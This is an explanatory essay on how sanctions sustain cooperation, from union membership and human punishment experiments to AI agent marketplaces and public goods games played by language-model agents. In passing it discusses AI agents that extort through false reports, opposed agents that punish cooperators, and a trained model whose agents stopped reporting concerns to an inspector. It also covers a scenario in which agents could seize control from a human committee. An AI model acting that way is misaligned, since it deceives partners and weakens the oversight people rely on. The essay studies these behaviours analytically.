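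Comparisons among all states show larger gaps. From 2000 to 2019, about half of workers in education and public administration had union coverage in states without right-to-work laws, compared with less than a quarter in states with them. But many right-to-work states adopted their laws in the 1940s, and people there may already have been less favourable to unions. Studies of earlier adoptions disagree. Ellwood and Fine estimated in 1987 that the laws passed between 1951 and 1977 lowered unionisation by 5 to 10 points in the long run, but a 2021 study by Farber and colleagues, using newer methods, found no significant effect.

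These results count against the strongest reading of Olson, that a large union without compulsion should disappear. They don't show that social pressure sustains unions, since private benefits could do the same. They also measure coverage, while the social custom model is about membership. A contract can cover a workplace for years after many of its workers stop paying dues, so membership may have fallen further than coverage.

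Five years of data also aren't enough to tell where the decline will end. Suppose a right-to-work law raises the cost of joining from 0 to 16 in a workforce where everyone is a member. If workers' sensitivities to pressure range up to 100, membership falls to 84 percent, then 81, and settles at 80. If they range only up to 60, membership falls to 73, 64, 58, 54 and 51 percent in the first five rounds and eventually reaches zero. A gradual fall could be the start of a collapse, or it could occur because old contracts take time to expire.

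Fortin and colleagues estimate that the laws also lowered wages by a little over 1 percent, although this estimate too is uncertain. *Wage and Employment Effects of Right-to-Work Laws in the 2010s* (Wexler 2022) also finds lower earnings, mostly in industries with high union coverage, and no significant effect on employment. In the worked example, the union's wage gain stayed the same however many workers left. If the gain shrinks as the union weakens, free riding also harms the workers who keep paying.

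### From workers to AI agents

No published work appears to model a union of AI agents with private types and sanctions on non-members, so applying the social custom model to AI agents is an analogy. *Towards Computational Social Dynamics of Semi-Autonomous AI Agents* (Lidarity, Ionize and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that form labour unions, but it is a spoof whose lead author is affiliated with an "Institute for Implausible Physics".

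The closest serious work is *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026). In its model, each AI agent has a private type, made up of its alignment (how far its aims depart from a human designer's) and its capability (which limits its actions). When several agents interact, their types also include their beliefs about each other. In one example, called peer discipline, a scoring system involving the other agents uses these beliefs to reward or penalise each agent. As in a union, agents help to discipline one another, but the designer sets the rewards, which can be as large as necessary and need not cost anything. In the union model, the sanction can be no larger than the members' disapproval, and it depends on how much each agent cares.

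Four premises of the union model therefore need checking for AI agents, beginning with visible membership. Co-workers can usually find out who belongs to a union, and membership in the model requires only paying dues. Agents that share work need a reliable record of who did it. If an agent that stays out loses standing with probability 0.9, and one that takes part loses it by mistake with probability 0.1, the pressure to join falls to 80 percent of what it was. Membership in the main example then settles at 72 percent instead of 80. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, no union survives. In the ten-agent example, a heavier sanction could make up for evidence this unreliable. In the union model, nobody can raise the sanction, because it depends on how much the agents mind losing their standing.

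*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a way to make such a system more reliable. An agent that observes a breach reports it. Once the breach is verified, every agent that deals with the offender lowers the offender's standing in proportion to the breach. The offender regains its standing once it remedies the breach. The proposal is modeled on the case of Cephu, a skilled hunter whom any member of his band, including those of the lowest status, could sanction until he rejoined the group.

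It is much less clear whether AI agents value a reputation. Kolt's doubts about stigma apply here. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that agents built on language models may respond to disapproval because they learned from human text, but adds that nobody knows whether disapproval changes their later conduct. The response might also differ between an agent that directs others and a temporary one created for a single task, or between agents that work for different organisations.

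Even a few agents who don't care at all about their standing would reduce membership by more than their own absence, because staying out also reduces the pressure on everyone else. If 20 percent of the agents in the main example are indifferent and the rest have the same range of sensitivities as before, stable membership falls from 80 to 58 percent. If more than 36 percent are indifferent, no union can last.

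An experiment in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) gives some evidence that language models respond to the size of a majority. Groups of 50 agents repeatedly chose between two opposing opinions, and their instructions gave them no rules or incentives to favour either. On a question about gender, the experimenters ran 25 simulations with Google's Gemma-3 27B from each of seven starting splits. Groups that started evenly split consistently moved towards the same opinion. But the final majority also depended on the starting split, and some groups that started unevenly split moved towards the other opinion.

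This resembles a tipping point, but agents in the experiment could change their opinions without giving anything up, whereas union members pay dues. The agents may also have been copying each other or treating the majority as evidence, without caring about their standing. ThePrint's *Overworked AI agents are turning ‘Marxists’. Stanford experiment shows why* describes an experiment by Andrew Hall, Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen in which agents given repetitive work complained about inequality and demanded collective bargaining rights. These demands resemble those of union members, but they don't show that an agent would give anything up to support collective bargaining.

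Loss of standing can work as a sanction only if agents keep the same identity over time. As with a ban, an agent can lose no more than the price of a new identity. If newcomers start with full standing and a new identity costs 10 a month to maintain, no agent would pay dues of 16, and the union collapses. If it costs 20, membership remains at 80 percent, because the threatened loss only has to exceed the dues.

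Solidarity also depends on how isolated the group is. Naylor expects it to be stronger among coal miners, who live and work largely among themselves, than among farm workers, who have more ties outside their occupation. Losing standing, like being banned, should therefore matter less to an agent that can find partners on other marketplaces.

The last premise of the union model is a shared interest. Nearly all workers covered by one contract want a higher wage. Identical copies of a language model may have less in common, because their instructions differ. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. They may be able to cooperate or may be competitors, and each may be unsure which. The paper predicts that agents in this position will hedge and protect themselves.

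It also describes how a corporation run by AI agents could employ others that don't share its goals, by giving them limited permissions and a small share of its resources to use for their own purposes. This is close to Olson's private benefit, and it doesn't require the agents to care what others think of them. It only works if the corporation can withhold the resources from agents that don't do their jobs, and if the agents can't get the same resources more easily elsewhere.

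Social pressure, like a uniform sanction in a large group, can lead agents to join a union even if they oppose its project, so high membership is weak evidence that members want the project to succeed. Members' treatment of non-members is more likely to reveal opposition, since an agent that wants the project to fail has little reason to pressure others to support it.

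## Who punishes, and whether the threat is believed

In the union model, workers lose nothing by disapproving of a non-member. Most other sanctions have some downside for whoever imposes them. A marketplace agent that refuses to deal with an offender loses a trading partner, and one that reports an offence uses computing time and risks retaliation. If no agent has a reason to impose a sanction despite its downside, an agent tempted to defect has little reason to fear it.

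### Second-order free riding

If one of the four agents in the linear game keeps its 20 tokens, it earns 12 more than it would by contributing them. Another agent can pay 1 token to take 3 from the offender, so taking away the whole 12 costs 4. If the offender contributes its 20 tokens in the next round, each of the other three agents gains 20 × 0.4 = 8. A lone punisher gains 4 overall, but it would gain 8 if another agent did the punishing. Letting others pay for punishment while benefiting from the cooperation it brings is called second-order free riding.

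Punishment in this example is itself a threshold public good, and one punisher is enough to provide it. If the three agents can't agree on who will punish, there is an equilibrium in which each punishes with probability 0.29. The chance that neither of the other two punishes is then one half, so an agent gains half of 8 on average by punishing, which equals the 4 it gives up to do so. The offender escapes punishment 35 percent of the time. In a group of a hundred with the same payoffs, it escapes about half the time.

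A self-interested agent has no reason to punish an offender the group will not meet again. A designer could program an agent to punish anyway, but its owner bears the resulting loss and would rather other owners' agents did the punishing, so the free-rider problem then arises among the owners.

### Punishment experiments with people

People often punish when it doesn't pay. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, described earlier, subjects in some periods could assign each other up to ten punishment points after seeing the contributions. Each point cut the target's income for that period by 10 percent. The punisher paid 1 token for one point and 30 for ten. In groups that stayed together, 82.5 percent of subjects contributed all their tokens in the last period with punishment.

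Members of a lasting group might punish because they would benefit if the offender reformed. Fehr and Gächter ruled out this motive in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002) by placing 240 students in groups of four and never letting the same two people meet twice. Each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target. Over six periods, 84 percent of the students punished at least once, and 74 percent of all punishments went from an above-average contributor to a below-average one. In the last period with punishment, 39 percent of the students contributed everything, while 59 percent contributed nothing in the last period without it.

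In a 2006 experiment, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 people choose in each of 30 periods between a group that allowed sanctions and rewards and one that did not. About a third chose the group with sanctions at first, and more than 90 percent did by the end. Contributions there rose almost to the maximum, while those in the other group fell almost to zero. Many people who had contributed little in the group without sanctions began contributing as soon as they switched. By the end, punishing cost little because few free riders remained.

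In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter found that punishment doesn't help everywhere. They had 1,120 participants in 16 cities play the linear game in fixed groups of four. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens out of 20 in Athens to 18.0 in Boston. In some cities, people often punished members who had contributed at least as much as they had, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. Some of it looked like revenge by people who had themselves been punished. Cities with more antisocial punishment had much lower contributions. A comparison of 16 cities can't establish that one caused the other, but it does show that a willingness to pay for punishment isn't enough if people punish the wrong targets.

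### When the punisher's objective is hidden

Agents of an opposed type have a stronger motive than revenge to punish cooperators. The agent whose owner is working with the fraudulent sellers gains if the other agents stop examining listings, so it can punish those that examine the most.

Suppose each agent's conduct comes before one randomly chosen fellow agent, which decides whether to impose a sanction of size s. Ordinary agents punish 90 percent of those that stayed out and, by mistake, 10 percent of those that took part. Opposed agents punish everyone that took part and nobody that stayed out. If a share w of the agents is opposed, the net expected sanction is

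(0.8 − 1.8w)s

The net expected sanction is 0.8s with no opposed agents, 0.62s if 10 percent are opposed, and 0.26s if 30 percent are. Above 44 percent, it is negative and punishment discourages taking part. Opposed agents lower the net expected sanction more than agents that never punish, which would reduce it only in proportion to their share of the agents.

Observers would have trouble identifying the opposed agents. Suppose 10 percent of agents are opposed and always punish cooperators, while the rest punish cooperators by mistake 10 percent of the time. The probability that an agent that punished a cooperator is opposed is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 53 percent. Punishing every such agent would therefore affect almost as many ordinary agents as opposed ones, and it would give ordinary agents another reason to leave enforcement to others. Identification is even harder when compliance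 is hidden, because observers don't know whether the target cooperated.

### The inspection game

A group can instead make one agent the inspector and pay it by results. Game theorists call this an inspection game. An agent decides whether to comply, and at the same time the inspector decides whether to check. Suppose a violation saves the agent 12 tokens but brings a fine of 30 if the inspector catches it. A check costs the inspector 3, and catching a violator earns it 15.

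If the inspector always checked, the agent would comply and the checks would be a waste. If it never checked, the agent would violate and checking would pay. The only equilibrium is one in which both randomise, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent:

- rate of checking = gain from a violation / fine = 12/30 = 40 percent
- rate of violation = cost of a check / reward for a catch = 3/15 = 20 percent

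The fine appears only in the first formula. Doubling it to 60 halves the rate of checking to 20 percent and leaves the rate of violation at 20 percent. If the inspector kept checking 40 percent of the time, the agent would face an expected fine of 24 for violating and would always comply. But the inspector would then catch nobody and would check less often until violating was worthwhile again. The expected fine is 12 before and after the increase, since 0.4 × 30 = 0.2 × 60. A larger sanction raised the net expected sanction in the earlier calculations because the chance of detection stayed fixed, but here that chance falls in proportion.

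Hidden costs don't change this. If the agents' costs of complying range evenly from 0 to 20, the inspector adjusts how often it checks until 20 percent of them violate. The violators are the agents with costs above 16, and the expected fine is 16 however large the fine is.

A higher fine still saves resources, because the inspector makes half as many checks. But to reduce violations, the group has to change the inspector's incentives. Doubling the reward for a catch to 30 would halve the violation rate to 10 percent. If the inspector kept the fine, raising it would also reduce violations, but the inspector would then have a reason to report false ones.

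The result depends on the inspector responding to its own payoff and being unable to commit to a rate of checking. If the fine were 30 and the inspector committed to checking 41 percent of the time, the expected fine would be 12.3 and the agent would always comply. Software may make such a commitment easier. A marketplace could publish a program that randomly selects a fixed share of examinations, provided that the agents can verify that the marketplace runs that program. The fine must also be larger than the gain from a violation, because a smaller fine would fail to deter even if the inspector always checked.

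Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested the prediction in a laboratory experiment and found that inspectors did check less when punishments were higher. The other half of the prediction, that higher punishment does not reduce crime, is less secure. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, conclude from two laboratory experiments that it does. People facing a higher fine may comply more because they don't fully anticipate that inspectors will check less. Agents that reason further ahead than people could therefore be harder to deter with higher fines.

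Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the inspection game to two AI agents in training: a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to check the answers. Their model adds a charge for checking an answer that turns out to be sound. The rate of violation becomes

(cost of a check + charge) / (reward for a catch + charge)

In the example, a charge of 5 raises the violation rate from 20 to 40 percent because it makes the inspector more reluctant to check. A group that wants to protect innocent agents from needless checks has to either accept more violations or raise the reward for catching them.

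Agarwal and colleagues also note that gradually learning agents will not in general settle at this equilibrium, so they let a controller keep changing both agents' rewards during training. With the language model Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced hallucinations on programming tasks by up to 52 percent. The result supports adjusting both agents' rewards, but it doesn't test whether heavier penalties alone would have left the error rate unchanged.

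### Committed defectors in large groups

A community without an inspector can punish by withdrawing cooperation. In the 1990s, the economists Michihiro Kandori and Glenn Ellison showed that this can work even among strangers who can't identify each other. In their "contagion" strategy, anyone who meets a defector starts defecting against everyone. A single defection eventually ends all cooperation, so a patient player doesn't defect, because it would lose its own future gains from cooperating. Ellison also noted that the threat is fragile, since one "crazy" player who always defects would trigger the collapse.

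Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, prove that no other strategy solves the problem in a large group if three conditions hold:

- The game is anonymous, meaning that an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others take each action.
- In any round, a defector earns more than a cooperator by at least some fixed margin.
- Some agents may be committed to defecting always, and the group is nearly as likely to contain n of them as n + 1. This is true, for example, if each agent independently has a 1 percent chance of being one.

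As the group grows, every equilibrium then approaches the outcome in which everyone defects, however patient the agents are and even if they can all see every action.

The reason is that a self-interested agent can imitate a committed defector. If the group contains 100 real defectors, an imitator makes it look as if there were 101. Since 101 is almost as likely as 100, the group's response can't push the imitator's expected payoff much below a real defector's. But real defectors earn more than cooperators in every round. Imitation is therefore unprofitable only if the self-interested agents hardly ever cooperate, which leaves almost nothing to gain by imitating.

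Sugaya and Wolitzky also give a bound for finite groups. A self-interested agent cooperates in at most a share

((1 + c)/c) × Δ

of rounds, with later rounds counting for less. Here c is the defector's advantage when payoffs run from 0 to 1, and Δ measures how much one extra defector changes the probabilities of the different numbers of defectors. In the linear game, a defector earns 20 more than a contributor, and payoffs in a large group run from about 0 to 52, so c is 0.385 and the first factor is 3.6. If each agent has a 1 percent chance of being a committed defector, Δ is about 0.04 with 10,000 agents, and cooperation can't exceed 14 percent. With a million agents, it can't exceed 1.4 percent. With only a hundred agents, the bound exceeds 100 percent and rules nothing out.

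Any large population of AI agents probably includes some that never contribute, because they malfunction, their owners forbid it or they are opposed types. The condition on the number of such agents could still fail when the agents are copies of one model. If 10,000 copies either all defect or all cooperate, a lone defector can't be a committed type and is exposed as an imitator of one. But different owners' instructions would make the copies vary, and Sugaya and Wolitzky note that the condition can hold even when a common factor influences all types, as long as they otherwise vary independently.

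A log prevents the failure only if agents can also direct their response at the offender, since the theorem holds even when every agent sees every action. If agents deal in pairs and recognise each other, each can stop cooperating with partners that cheated it, and cooperation among the others survives. In a large group this requires great patience, because any two agents seldom meet. An agent that can return under a new name also escapes this response.

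Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, find that targeting is enough only if the group can hold a defector's payoff below the population average. Voluntary rewards for contributors fail this test. An agent that neither contributes nor pays rewards always does better than average, because payments among the others only redistribute money and lose a little to transaction costs. Fines on non-contributors can pass the test if the target cannot refuse to pay. Rewards can also get a large group to contribute if they come from a single payer that has enough money and is known to be self-interested rather than committed to paying nothing.

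Recognising partners is not enough when cooperation also benefits bystanders. Suppose an agent gives up 4 to help a partner, who gains 10. Cooperation is then impossible in a large group with committed defectors if every bystander gains more than (10 − 4)/2 = 3 from each act of help. Defectors would gain so much from others' cooperation that their partners' refusals could not bring them below the average payoff. The shared list of fraudulent listings is an extreme case, because bystanders gain as much from an examination as anyone else. The threat to stop working is not enough to protect the list, so the agents need a sanction such as a fine or exclusion from it.

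The 2020 argument also extends to Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem about large groups in which every member has a veto. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a version that allows some correlation between types if payments are bounded. So similarity among AI agents helps a group less than earlier results suggested, unless one agent's type largely reveals the others' or the group can impose very large payments.

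### Enforcers with a stake in cooperation

A specialised enforcer can target offenders, but it needs a reason to. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2018) models producers who can contribute, at some loss to themselves, to the benefit of one another and the enforcer. After seeing the contributions, the enforcer can harm any producer, also at some loss to itself. If it fails to punish an offender, all producers stop contributing, and the enforcer loses its share of the benefits.

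When the enforcer can punish effectively enough, cooperation is highest if it punishes the offender once, as harshly as it is willing to, and everyone then resumes cooperating, including with the offender. If the producers also withdrew cooperation from the offender, they would hurt the offender more, but the enforcer would gain less from continued cooperation and so would be willing to punish less harshly.

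Suppose cooperation is worth 5 per round to the enforcer and to each producer, and each values the next round at 90 percent of the current one. Future cooperation is then worth 45, so the enforcer will give up as much as 45 to punish an offender. If the producers also suspend cooperation for three rounds after an offence, future cooperation is worth only 32.8. The next table shows the most that an offender can lose.

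| Harm to the offender per token spent | Enforcer alone | Enforcer and three-round suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 135 | 98.4 + 12.2 = 110.6 |
| 0.5 | 22.5 | 16.4 + 12.2 = 28.6 |

The suspension weakens the threat if the enforcer is effective and strengthens it otherwise. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find the same pattern. When the enforcer is weaker, the best arrangement has the community respond too. The community may require the offender to contribute more than usual in the next round or, if it can exclude the offender, withhold the benefits of cooperation for a while.

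Specialised enforcement is also less fragile than contagion, where one accidental defection can start a collapse. With an enforcer, a collapse requires both an accidental defection and a failure to punish it.

These results hold when everyone sees all past behaviour and under several weaker assumptions about what agents observe. In *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2015), an earlier version of this work, producers in a large population choose their contributions before learning whom they will meet, so they cannot refuse to help a known offender without also withholding help from others. Agents that trade under disposable names are in a similar position.

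A marketplace operator resembles the enforcer in the model, because it earns commissions only while agents trade. A public log of offences and penalties would let the agents see whether the operator punishes offences. But the threat of collapse works only if the agents are willing to leave when the operator fails to punish, which is hard to believe if they have nowhere else to trade.

The model also assumes that everyone knows the enforcer benefits from cooperation. The threat of cooperation collapsing would not discipline an enforcer with opposed interests, because it would welcome the collapse. The model leaves out committed defectors. The enforcer would have to give up some of its own payoff to punish them in every round, without changing what they do.

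### Extortion by false report

Many communities rely on members to report offences that others didn't see. *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo, 2020) shows that a member can use the same reports for extortion. In the paper's model, one long-lived party deals with a series of short-lived agents. Each agent chooses how hard to work, and the long-lived party then decides how much to pay. Nobody else sees either choice, but the agent can send a public message that later agents read.

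Suppose a company's purchasing agent (the buyer) hires a series of agents to examine listings and pays each one afterwards. A good examination costs the examiner 6, and the agreed price is 10. If an examiner reports that the buyer didn't pay, later examiners refuse to work for the buyer, which costs the buyer 15. The buyer therefore pays honest examiners. But an examiner can do nothing and threaten to file the same report unless the buyer pays it 9. The buyer is better off paying 9 than losing 15, so the examiner earns 9 by shirking and only 4 (10 minus 6) by working.

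Agents whose reports trigger sanctions may be tempted to use them for extortion. Barron and Guo model a long-lived party that deals with a series of agents, each of which can threaten to report it for cheating unless it pays. They prove that in every equilibrium no agent works and the long-lived party pays nothing, however patient it is. An agent can threaten the same harm whether or not it worked, so the threat removes its reason to work. Without such threats, the same reports could have sustained cooperation.

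The remedy is to make a report count for more when the accuser did its part. Suppose a report harms the buyer only if an independent check finds that the examiner did the work. If the check finds this for 90 percent of examiners that worked and 20 percent of those that didn't, an examiner that worked can threaten an expected loss of 13.5, compared with only 3 for one that shirked. An examiner can then gain up to 13.5 − 6 = 7.5 by working, compared with 3 by shirking. Checking whether the buyer paid usually doesn't help, because it doesn't show whether the examiner did the work.

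A continuing relationship between the two parties can also deter extortion, since the buyer can then expect a reward for refusing to pay a shirker. Barron and Guo find that such a relationship can support work that costs up to three times what each party would lose if the relationship broke down. For work costing 6, each party must therefore stand to lose at least 2.

Real cases fit parts of this account. Barron and Guo describe Airbnb hosts who changed guests' accommodation at the last minute and used scathing reviews to deter refund requests. On eBay, sellers threatened to give bad reviews to buyers who complained, and research they cite found that this lowered sellers' effort and buyers' satisfaction. Both sites survived, however, and Barron and Guo do not expect everyone to practise extortion. Their strongest result assumes that agents always carry out their threats, though Barron and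 Guo obtain similar results when the parties bargain over the message instead.

AI agents could meet that assumption more easily than people, since an agent might be able to show the buyer the code that will send the report. Temporary agents, and agents that can easily take on new identities, also resemble the model's short-lived agents, which have no continuing relationship to lose. A log of who did the work would help much more than a log of payments, but only if the accused can't tamper with it to make an honest accuser look like a shirker.

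The reporting system proposed in *Law at the Speed of AI*, in which agents lower an offender's standing once a breach is verified, would therefore also need to examine the accuser's conduct. Even that would not stop every false report, because an opposed agent that wants the buyer to lose its partners doesn't need a payment and may do the work honestly but still file a false report.

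## Experiments with language-model agents that can sanction each other

Researchers first studied sanctions among artificial agents using reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn more reward. In 2017, Joel Leibo and co-workers introduced a class of games for studying when self-interested learning agents cooperate. Tang and colleagues' agents, described earlier, also learn when to punish. A language model normally stops learning from reward once it is deployed, so it can respond to a sanction only if the sanction appears in its prompt, as a rule or in the record of past rounds.

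### Agents that choose whether to face sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted the experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which most people eventually moved to a group with sanctions. Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. In each round, an agent joins either a group with sanctions or one without, then decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to the group's project. The project multiplies contributions by 1.6 and shares the result equally among the members. In the group with sanctions, a member can then spend tokens to reward or punish others, and each token spent either gives the target 1 token or takes 3 away.

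If all seven agents are in one group, an agent that keeps its 20 tokens earns 15.4 more than it would by contributing them. The other six can outweigh this gain by spending one token each on punishment, which costs the agent 18 tokens. It takes more than 15 tokens to outweigh the gain with rewards. Agents pay for sanctions from a separate budget of 20 tokens and keep what they don't spend. Under the paper's formula, only the group with sanctions gets this budget, but the earnings reported in the paper are possible only if everyone received it. Each agent therefore earns 52 tokens a round if all contribute everything and 40 if nobody contributes, as long as nobody punishes.

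Agents saw what everyone had contributed and which sanctions they had received, but the agents' labels changed each round, so nobody could build a reputation. They could not talk to each other. The prompts stated no goal, but all seven agents were copies with the same instructions, so no agent had a private objective different from the others'.

| Model | Average contribution | Rounds in the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Contributions of 5 tokens or less |
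|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

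The bottom five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the other four, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not lead to cooperation. But o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning setting rose from low to high. The figures for o3-mini at its high setting and for o1-preview each come from a single run, while the others are averages of five. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

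Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas the people in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. Those people contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as much as Llama. A reward leaves the group's total unchanged, because the receiver gains what the giver spends, while each punishment token destroys 4 tokens in total. The one group of o3-mini agents at the high setting earned only 37 tokens a round, less than if nobody had contributed or punished, although its contributions alone would have brought in about 47.5. Rewards that work among seven copies may not work in large groups, where Sugaya and Wolitzky showed that voluntary rewards cannot sustain cooperation if some agents are committed to defecting.

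It's hard to tell from this experiment whether the sanctions caused the cooperation, because the agents chose their own group. A model that tends to contribute may also tend to pick the group with sanctions. The agents' written reasons fit this explanation. Agents whose cooperation grew over time gave cooperative arguments 63 percentage points more often than agents that drifted into defection, while the defectors more often cited the Nash equilibrium. These figures rely on GPT-4o's classification of the reasons, and the reason an agent wrote may not be what produced its choice.

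### A punishment stage that lowers contributions

A cleaner test gives only some groups a punishment stage. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft by Po Han Teo, runs this test with the linear public goods game from the marketplace example. Four copies of a Qwen 2.5 model play ten rounds with the same payoffs. In the punishment version, each agent sees the others' contributions and can assign each of them up to ten points. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and takes 3 from the target, who does not learn who assigned it. Compliance is again visible, and the agents are again identical, with no stated goal.

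In the human experiment that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Among the language models, it lowered them slightly at every model size, measured in billions of adjustable parameters.

| Model size | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, punishment | Difference | Extra punishment per token contributed, all rounds | Extra punishment per token contributed, round 1 |
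|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

The last two columns show whom the agents punished. A positive number means that agents who contributed more received more punishment, as in the antisocial punishment that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found in some cities. Teo rules out revenge because the punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to the punishment it imposed in the next. He says the models reflexively punish the most conspicuous contributor, starting in the first round, when there is nothing to avenge.

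This account fits the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters but not the one with 7 billion, which punished low contributors in the first round but high contributors over the whole game. It also can't explain why contributions fell with the 3-billion-parameter model, whose punishment was unrelated to contributions, or with the largest model, which did punish low contributors. Teo treats the targeting result as secondary and in need of replication.

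The wording of the punishment stage may affect contributions more than having the stage at all. Teo ran the same stage under four names. With the 14-billion-parameter model, final contributions were 10.7 tokens when the prompt called the points "punishment" and 5.9 when it called them "points", a gap more than twice the effect of punishment in the table. With the 7-billion-parameter model, contributions were 16.0 when the prompt used the word "fee", slightly above the 15.6 without punishment. The table's range of −0.25 to −2.32 covers only prompts that used the word "deduction".

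Two features of the simulation may also have weakened the threat of punishment. When the program couldn't find a number in an agent's reply, it counted the reply as no punishment. None of the contribution prompts that Teo prints mentions a punishment stage. If agents in the punishment version saw these same prompts, a sanction of any size could hardly deter them, because they had no warning of it when they decided what to contribute and could at most notice that their earnings were lower than expected.

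### One model at several stages of training

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with a different kind of model. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in organisations where a chief executive agent hires up to eight specialists. All the agents run on the same model, and training rewards them for the organisation's joint result. The training did not include a public goods game, but the researchers had copies of the model saved during training play one, with and without a punishment stage.

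With punishment, average contributions stayed between 94 and 97 percent of the endowment throughout training. Without it, they rose from about half at training step 50 to 81 percent at step 100, then fell to 31 percent at step 150 and recovered to between 50 and 53 percent by steps 186 to 200. The later copies still contributed generously at first, but gave less as the game went on. From step 150 onwards, 71 percent of games ended with a round in which nobody contributed, compared with 23 percent at step 100.

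Punishment can therefore look almost unnecessary or indispensable, depending on which copy one tests. It raises contributions by about 15 percentage points at step 100 and about 65 at step 150, although contributions under punishment are nearly the same at both steps. All the agents run on one model, so their private objectives don't differ, and the game doesn't show whether the threat would work as well on agents trained separately.

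A second game, a stag hunt, helps explain the fall. Each agent can join a hunt that yields a large payoff only if enough others join, or take a smaller, certain payoff. The hunt is a threshold project like those in earlier sections, and it needed six of the eight agents. The share of agents that joined fell from 98 to 56 percent over training. Their written reasoning mentioned the safety of the certain payoff more often, but did not become more selfish. Zarov and colleagues conclude that cooperation lasts when a rule enforces it or it benefits the agents within the game, and declines when it relies on trust.

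The same training also changed how willing agents were to report to an outside authority. In a scenario where agents could take control away from a human committee, none did at any stage. At training step 50, at least one agent in every run reported a concern to an independent inspector, but from step 100 onwards agents did so in at most 7 percent of runs. Reports of a doctored safety document also fell, but later recovered. Agents that respond well to punishment may therefore still be poor at reporting, and a sanctioning scheme that relies on reports needs agents that do both well.

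### Managers, talk and elections

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) lets only one agent, the manager, punish others, whereas every agent in a group could punish in the experiments so far. Five agents play 20 rounds of a linear game in which each contributed token returns 0.32 to every agent. Each round, the manager can spend up to 10 tokens of its own earnings on punishment and 10 on rewards. Each token spent takes 3 from the target or gives it 3. Only the manager sees individual contributions. The workers see the total, so they can't tell who complied. The agents' objectives are less hidden, since every prompt contains the same instruction to maximise one's own earnings.

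A worker that keeps all its tokens gains 13.6, so deterring it takes about 4.5 punishment tokens. If the worker then contributes everything, the manager gets back 6.4 in each later round, which makes punishment worthwhile even for a selfish manager. But 10 tokens can deter only two workers that keep everything per round. If all four workers shirk, the manager must also use rewards, or rely on each worker being deterred by the chance that it will be one of the two punished.

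Seyedin and colleagues report that the manager's power to punish raised cooperation by xAI's Grok 3 from 16 to 100 percent, and by Alibaba's Qwen Plus from 0 to between 56 and 76 percent. They count any contribution above zero as cooperation. But the groups with managers could also exchange messages, while the groups they are compared with could not. Another of their experiments allowed messages without a manager:

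| Model | Cooperation, no messages | Cooperation, no messages, second experiment | Cooperation, messages but no manager | Average contribution, messages but no manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 99.5% | 100% | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 55.5% | 93% | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 97% | 100% | 15.1 |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 4.5% | 95% | 19.0 |
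| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0% | 62% | 5.7 |

Messages alone brought Grok to 95 percent and Qwen to 62 percent, so the manager added little for either. This agrees with the large human experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, in which communication was the most useful predictor of how well groups did under punishment. The figures are unreliable, however. The first two columns describe the same conditions, yet Gemini's rate differs between them by 40 points and DeepSeek's by 33. Each condition had between two and five games, and Seyedin and colleagues don't report how much the results varied from game to game.

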